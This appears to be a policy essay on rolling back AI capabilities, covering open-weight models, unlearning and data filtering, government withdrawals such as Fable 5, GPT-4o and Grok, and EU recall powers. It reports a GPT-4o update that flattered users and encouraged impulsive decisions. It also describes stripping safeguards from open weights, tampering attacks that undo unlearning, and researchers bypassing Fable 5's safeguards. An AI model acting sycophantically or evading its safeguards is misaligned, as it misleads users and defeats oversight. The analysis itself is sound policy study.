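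The floor also limits how much breakout time a deletion can add. In the earlier example, deleting the best generation of models added about seven months, assuming that open models were a generation behind. If a violator could start from an open model only three months behind, the deletion would add about three months.

All these figures exclude models that companies have built but not released. Deleting those would remove more capability, though the public would not notice.

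Anything that slows open-weight models limits the level of capability available to everyone. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic introduced new safeguards against distillation in October 2026. Such safeguards can protect a closed model only while its answers are still secret, and they do not affect copies that developers have already made.

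### Limiting use when the copies remain

Governments can still reduce how many people use an open model and how easily.

| Target of the rule | Use it could reduce | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting companies | Use by customers who rent access | Copies on private chips |
| Download sites | Casual downloading | Existing copies, and sites abroad |
| Commercial use | Use in the products of law-abiding companies | Secret use, and use abroad |
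| Government purchasing | Use by agencies and their contractors | All other use |
| Chips | Private use of the largest models | Smaller models |

Restricting chips is the only measure that would hinder someone who already has a model's weights and ignores the law. Even at half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 would need 1.4 terabytes of fast memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so the model would need at least 18 of them. The MIRI draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s outside monitored sites would therefore just about prevent people from running Kimi K3 privately, although they could still run it slowly from cheaper memory.

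Smaller models would soon get around a limit on chips. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the frontier within a year. If that continues, the limit would delay private access to a given capability by about a year. To delay it longer, governments would also have to stop developers from training and publishing those smaller models.

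The United States has so far not banned Chinese open models outright. In July 2026, after the announcement of Kimi K3, officials considered trade restrictions, limits on government purchasing and security warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, notes that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. Trade restrictions have the same weakness. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to it, but Americans can still download its models.

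By November the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a milder rule that would require companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models, as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports. The aim would be to embarrass companies into switching without angering Beijing or regulating industry more heavily. It is unclear whether the plan will go ahead.

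### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report examines Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool.

The companies' reasons were mostly practical. Chinese models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best closed ones, and the committees found no American open-weight model that could compete at the same price. In AISI's hacking tests, one long run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A company that runs an open model itself can also keep its data private, and no supplier can change or retire the model.

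Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The models run on computers in the United States, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. A ban on payments to China would therefore not have affected either company, but a rule for American hosting companies would have.

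The committees' chairmen compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American phone carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to trace, because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. Their argument about tracing is convincing. But replacing a model that a company knows about should be easier than replacing radio equipment on thousands of towers, though the committees say it can still take months.

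The report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and requiring an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). The committees also want an American programme to build open-weight models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill with a similar purpose.

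These measures could make American companies less dependent on China, but they would not roll back AI capabilities. Airbnb would replace one open model with another of similar strength. If the American programme produced a better open model than China's, it would increase the capabilities available to everyone, including attackers.

### Removing a dangerous ability before release

No technique can remove an ability from copies that people have already downloaded. Developers can try to remove it before they publish the model, which would cap some abilities and leave the rest available.

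Most developers rely on training a model to refuse harmful requests, but the ability to fulfill those requests stays in the weights. AISI warns that anyone who has the weights can often reverse the training easily. The House Homeland Security Committee says stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's latest model costs a few thousand dollars. CAISI also found that, even with its safeguards intact, GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than comparable American models.

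*Unlearning* is an attempt to remove the ability itself. A developer trains a finished model further until it answers badly on a chosen subject, such as dangerous viruses. So far the results have not lasted. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* and found that 16 steps of further training could undo even the best of them. A step is one round of adjustments to the weights, and building a large model takes many thousands of them.

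In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) suggest that unlearning changes a model's answers but leaves most of the underlying ability in place. They therefore trained a second, partly scrambled model to imitate the first model's answers, so that it would pick up the behaviour without the hidden ability. In small tests on language and arithmetic, the second model resisted retraining as well as a model that had never seen the unwanted material. The method needed 60 to 80 percent of the computing power of training from scratch.

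*Data filtering* keeps a model from learning a subject by removing it from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights and filtered text related to biological threats out of the data for some of them. The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biological-threat text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

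This is the most encouraging result so far, but it has limits. The original training used about 550 billion tokens, so the models withstood retraining on only about 0.05 percent as much text. A state could retrain them on far more. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it along with the question, for example through a search tool.

Filters also miss some of the text they are meant to remove. Anthropic researchers reported in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) that their filter cut a model's margin over random guessing by a third on questions about weapons of mass destruction. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues try to deal with the text that filters miss by steering what the model learns about a subject into a reserved group of weights, then deleting those weights. In a small model trained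 on Wikipedia, restoring the deleted knowledge of biology took seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard unlearning method.

It is uncertain whether any of this works at the frontier. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and a more capable model may work out facts missing from its training data. Hacking is a harder case than biology. A developer can remove texts about biological viruses without hurting most customers, but the skills for breaking into software overlap heavily with those for writing and repairing it, which is much of what customers want.

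### The case for publishing

Some benefits of open weights come from the same permanence that makes a rollback impossible. The US government cut off Anthropic's customers in June 2026, but no government can do that to a company or country that has its own copy of a model.

Mozilla gives examples of people whom large AI companies have little reason to serve. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. Open models also put pressure on the prices of closed ones. Researchers need access to weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's.

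Attackers and defenders can both use open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

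The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In early October, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who favours open models, wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic's Mythos had leaked in April. More than a month earlier, Zhipu had published GLM-5.3, which he considered about as capable, and little seemed to have changed. A wave of serious software flaws followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous and doubts that "fine" was the right word.

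Evidence from the same period supports Lambert's critics. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that had not yet reached users. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest financial institutions with a tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports that the House committees cite. Lambert replies to the Firefox result that finding a flaw is only one step in a successful attack. This is true, but several months without a disaster are weak evidence of what the next open model will make possible.

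### The case for capping before release

A company cannot undo the publication of a dangerous model, but if it keeps a model closed for too long, it loses some months of benefits and can still publish it later. This is a good reason to test a model thoroughly before publication, including what it could do after users modify it.

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Even these versions were weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had not rated as highly dangerous in either field, so the company released gpt-oss. If a model failed such a test, the developer could keep it closed or retrain it on filtered data.

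If one company withholds a model's weights but another soon publishes an equally capable model, the first company's caution may gain only a few months. Those months are still useful. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. A rule could guarantee that time by banning the release of weights until closed models of the same strength had been in use for, say, a year.

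An American rule on open models would do little by itself, because Chinese companies publish the strongest ones and Amazon's is about three months behind them. The American government has not tried such a rule. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing models' hacking abilities leaves out open models.

Violations of an international rule against publishing models above a certain strength would be easy to detect, since a developer cannot publish a model in secret. But by the time inspectors saw one, people around the world would have copies of the model. The rule would therefore need penalties heavy enough to deter companies from publishing, and they would not deter an anonymous thief who leaked a closed model.

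China may limit publication for its own reasons. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The committees see this as a way to profit from foreign companies' dependence. Such limits could also slow the growth of the AI capabilities available to anyone, which would give China and the United States a shared interest in a rule on publication even if they agreed on little else.

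## AI systems that were withdrawn, restricted or ordered deleted

A company that keeps its weights private can withdraw a model from everyone within hours. Companies have done this several times since 2023, sometimes on a government's orders. Customers usually lost a version, a feature or access from one country, and the company kept the weights.

| Case | Who decided | What users lost | How long it lasted |
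|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Italy's data protection authority | Access from one country | Four weeks |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI | One version of a model | Permanently |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI | A model in ChatGPT | About a day, for paying customers |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | OpenAI | The same model in ChatGPT | Still in effect |
| Grok's image editing, January 2026 | xAI, under pressure from governments | Some kinds of picture | Users evaded the limits from the start |
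| Fable 5, June 2026 | US government | Access everywhere | 19 days |

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further and ordered companies to delete models, though only specialised ones.

### OpenAI reverses an update, then retires a model

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The fault was obvious by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that staff changed the model's standing instructions that night, began restoring the previous version on Monday and took about 24 hours to finish. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reports that ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time and that free users got the old version back first.

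Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to go ahead. A new training signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers, probably contributed to the flattery.

The reversal was quick because OpenAI still had the earlier version. Companies therefore have a safety reason to keep old weights, and a deletion rule would need to allow for that. No outsider confirmed the reversal. Users could notice that the flattery had stopped but could not check which version they were using.

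Removing GPT-4o altogether was much harder. OpenAI took it out of ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Some had become attached to the model's warm, eager-to-please style and objected even though GPT-5 was more capable.

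OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o again on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice, and this time did not restore it. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had given newer models more personality and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure may understate users' attachment to the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) points out. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, 0.1 percent of whom would be 800,000 people, although the number on any one day would be lower.

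Users protested again, and some tried to build their own versions of the model, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. The retirement applied only to ChatGPT, and software developers could still pay to use the original model through OpenAI's programming interface.

### Italy suspends ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, did not tell people about it, and did not check users' ages. The Garante was also concerned about a recent leak of some users' chat titles and payment details. Under European privacy law, it could impose the order immediately and threaten a fine of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover.

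OpenAI responded by blocking visitors from Italy. Anyone in the country could confirm that the website was unavailable, but people could get around the block with software that hid their location. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that use of this software rose. They also compared the coding output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered, evidently because programmers found substitutes or ways around the block.

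The deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, called the order disproportionate. In April the Garante published conditions for lifting it, and ChatGPT returned on the 28th. OpenAI had added a privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a question about the user's age. It did not have to retrain or delete the model. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company said it would appeal.

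The Garante used the suspension as leverage, much as governments use sanctions. It obtained changes within a month because OpenAI wanted to return to the Italian market and the changes were easy to make. A regulator that wanted a company to give up a capability would have much less to offer in return.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 came closest to rolling back frontier AI capabilities. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for selected organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed.

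According to Digital Applied's *Fable 5 & Mythos Hit US Export Controls* (2026), a letter under the Export Control Reform Act required a licence before foreigners could use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this an escalation in the use of export controls. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

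Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow weakness should not be "cause for recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

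If those tests are right, the order barely reduced what attackers could do. The government may reasonably have worried that a method that worked on one task would lead to others, but it gave no details in its letter. Anthropic's position was that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process, which this order did not follow.

The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), government testers judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic promised the government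 earlier access to future models and more help with testing them.

Bove (2026) concludes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the market had returned to where it was before the order. The underlying model was the same, but the government had shown that it could switch off a leading model in an afternoon. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that around the same time the government asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

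### Limits on Grok's image editing

Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, edit photographs to undress the people in them, some of whom were children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10 percent of X's worldwide revenue, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). California began its own investigation on 14 January, and X announced new limits the same day. Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. X would also stop users from generating such pictures where they were illegal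 and let only paying subscribers create images, DW reported.

The limits on Grok did not work properly at first. The Washington Times (2026) cited several reports that Grok was still undressing people, and TechSpot reported that the restriction was easy to bypass. Malaysia nevertheless restored access later in January, and Indonesia did so in early February.

A limit on one feature is harder to check than a complete shutdown. Inspectors can see at once that a website is closed, but they must try many different requests to find out whether a model will still produce a forbidden picture. The company can also change the filters at any time. In July, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

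European law already required X to assess the risks of its service, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok. By early December 2026 the European Commission had not decided the case it opened in January, so the law has done little yet to ensure that X's limits last.

### Orders to delete a model

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Since 2019 it has sometimes required companies to delete algorithms built on data they obtained unlawfully, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement.

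Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used customers' pictures to develop face recognition software, which it sold to other businesses. The US Federal Trade Commission accused it of misleading customers about face recognition and of keeping photographs after people had closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had 90 days to delete the models it had developed with the pictures and had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

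The FTC relied on the penalties for lying and for breaking the order, rather than sending inspectors to look for copies. Those penalties are probably enough to deter a small company with little to gain by cheating. They would be much weaker against a government, or a company whose whole value lay in one model.

By the time of the settlement, Everalbum had changed its name to Paravision and released a new face recognition model, which it said used none of the Ever photographs. The deletion therefore removed the old models without rolling back the company's capability. The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid was more effective. Rite Aid had to delete its customers' face images and any models built from them. It was also banned from using face recognition for surveillance in its shops for five years, which prevented it from simply rebuilding the system.

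Similar orders against a frontier model would be far more drastic, because a developer cannot remove one person's data from a model trained on trillions of words. It would have to delete the model or retrain it at enormous cost. Courts have less destructive options. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books and to destroy the pirated files, but the settlement did not require it to delete any model. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was lawful.

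A later government can also reverse such restrictions. In 2024 the FTC barred Rytr, a small AI company, from selling a tool that wrote fake customer reviews. The FTC set the order aside a year later, after the Trump administration told the agency to review past cases that might burden AI.

### Recall powers in the EU

The European Union's AI Act explicitly allows regulators to take models off the market. It distinguishes a *withdrawal*, which stops further supply, from a *recall*, which gets a system back from its users or disables it.

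For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, this power belongs to the European Commission. It can examine a model and demand access to it, including its source code. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can then request that the developer meet its legal duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026.

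National authorities have a similar power over AI systems, meaning finished products that may contain a model. They can order a dangerous system withdrawn or recalled, normally within 15 working days.

Officials could use a recall under the AI Act to cut off access to a system only in the EU. The developer could keep the weights and serve customers elsewhere, so the Act does not give officials a way to eliminate a capability.

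The Act also bans some uses of AI outright, and eight of these bans, including one on social scoring, took effect in February 2025. The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, added a ban on systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) says this ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover or €35 million. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still available in the EU the next day. One day is too short to judge the ban, but officials will have to pursue many small operators, some outside Europe.

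Products already on the market get different treatment under different parts of the Act:

| Already on the market | What the Act requires after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|
| Systems for a banned use | Stop when the ban takes effect |
| General-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Generative systems released before 2 August 2026 | Mark their output as AI-made from 2 December 2026 |
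| High-risk systems, such as those for hiring | Comply only if their design changes significantly after the rules begin, now in December 2027 for most and August 2028 for those in regulated products; systems used by public authorities have until August 2030 |

Under the Commission's guidelines, developers also need not retrain older models where they cannot correct what they did in past training. Apart from its bans, European law is therefore less strict on existing AI than on new AI. The MIRI draft treaty also treats existing AI less strictly.

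### Do people resist a loss more than a delay?

Psychologists have found that people usually demand more to give something up than they would have paid to get it. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, some participants received a mug and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Others had no mug and named the amount of money they would like just as much as getting one. Both groups were choosing between a mug and money, but the typical owner wanted $7.12 and the typical participant without a mug wanted only $3.12. If voters felt the same way about AI, a rollback would meet about twice as much resistance as a cap that denied them an equal benefit.

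But the size of this effect depends on the method. In 2005 the economists Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler trained participants carefully in how the pricing worked, and the gap for mugs disappeared. The gap may be larger for online services. Cass Sunstein, a law professor, found that people wanted many times more money to give up Facebook for a month than they would pay to use it. Some were probably just annoyed at the idea of paying for something free.

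None of these studies compared losing an AI model with never getting a better one. The withdrawals loosely fit the theory. GPT-4o had been available for 15 months when OpenAI first removed it, and the protest led the company to restore it within a day. Customers had used the faulty April update for only a few days, and many welcomed its removal. Users lost nothing they already had when OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

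It therefore seems easiest to withdraw a model soon after its release, before people have built habits or products around it. Fable 5 had been out for three days. Its users could also fall back on Anthropic's older models, and other companies' models remained on sale. No government has yet withdrawn all the strongest models at once. That would be much harder, since OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026.

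Businesses have practical reasons to resist the withdrawal of a model. On a Microsoft support forum, a developer who had heard that a model would retire in six weeks wanted to switch "before my prod [live product] goes down" (*Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, Patel, 2026). Even if the replacement is better, a company must test its product again, because the new model may answer the same request differently. *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes the temporary access to some older models that OpenAI offers business customers so that they can finish projects and adapt.

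Developers also have a lot to lose from a shutdown. Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public when the government cut off Fable 5, and that the risk of another shutdown could have hurt those plans. Citing Politico, he also reports that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. Legal power mattered more than persuasion, since Anthropic obeyed the order within hours.

Governments could reduce resistance to a rollback by giving several months' notice, as OpenAI in effect did with GPT-4o between its first and second attempts to withdraw it. In a deliberate rollback of dangerous models, though, notice would also give companies and governments time to make hidden copies, and other developers time to distil the models before they disappeared.
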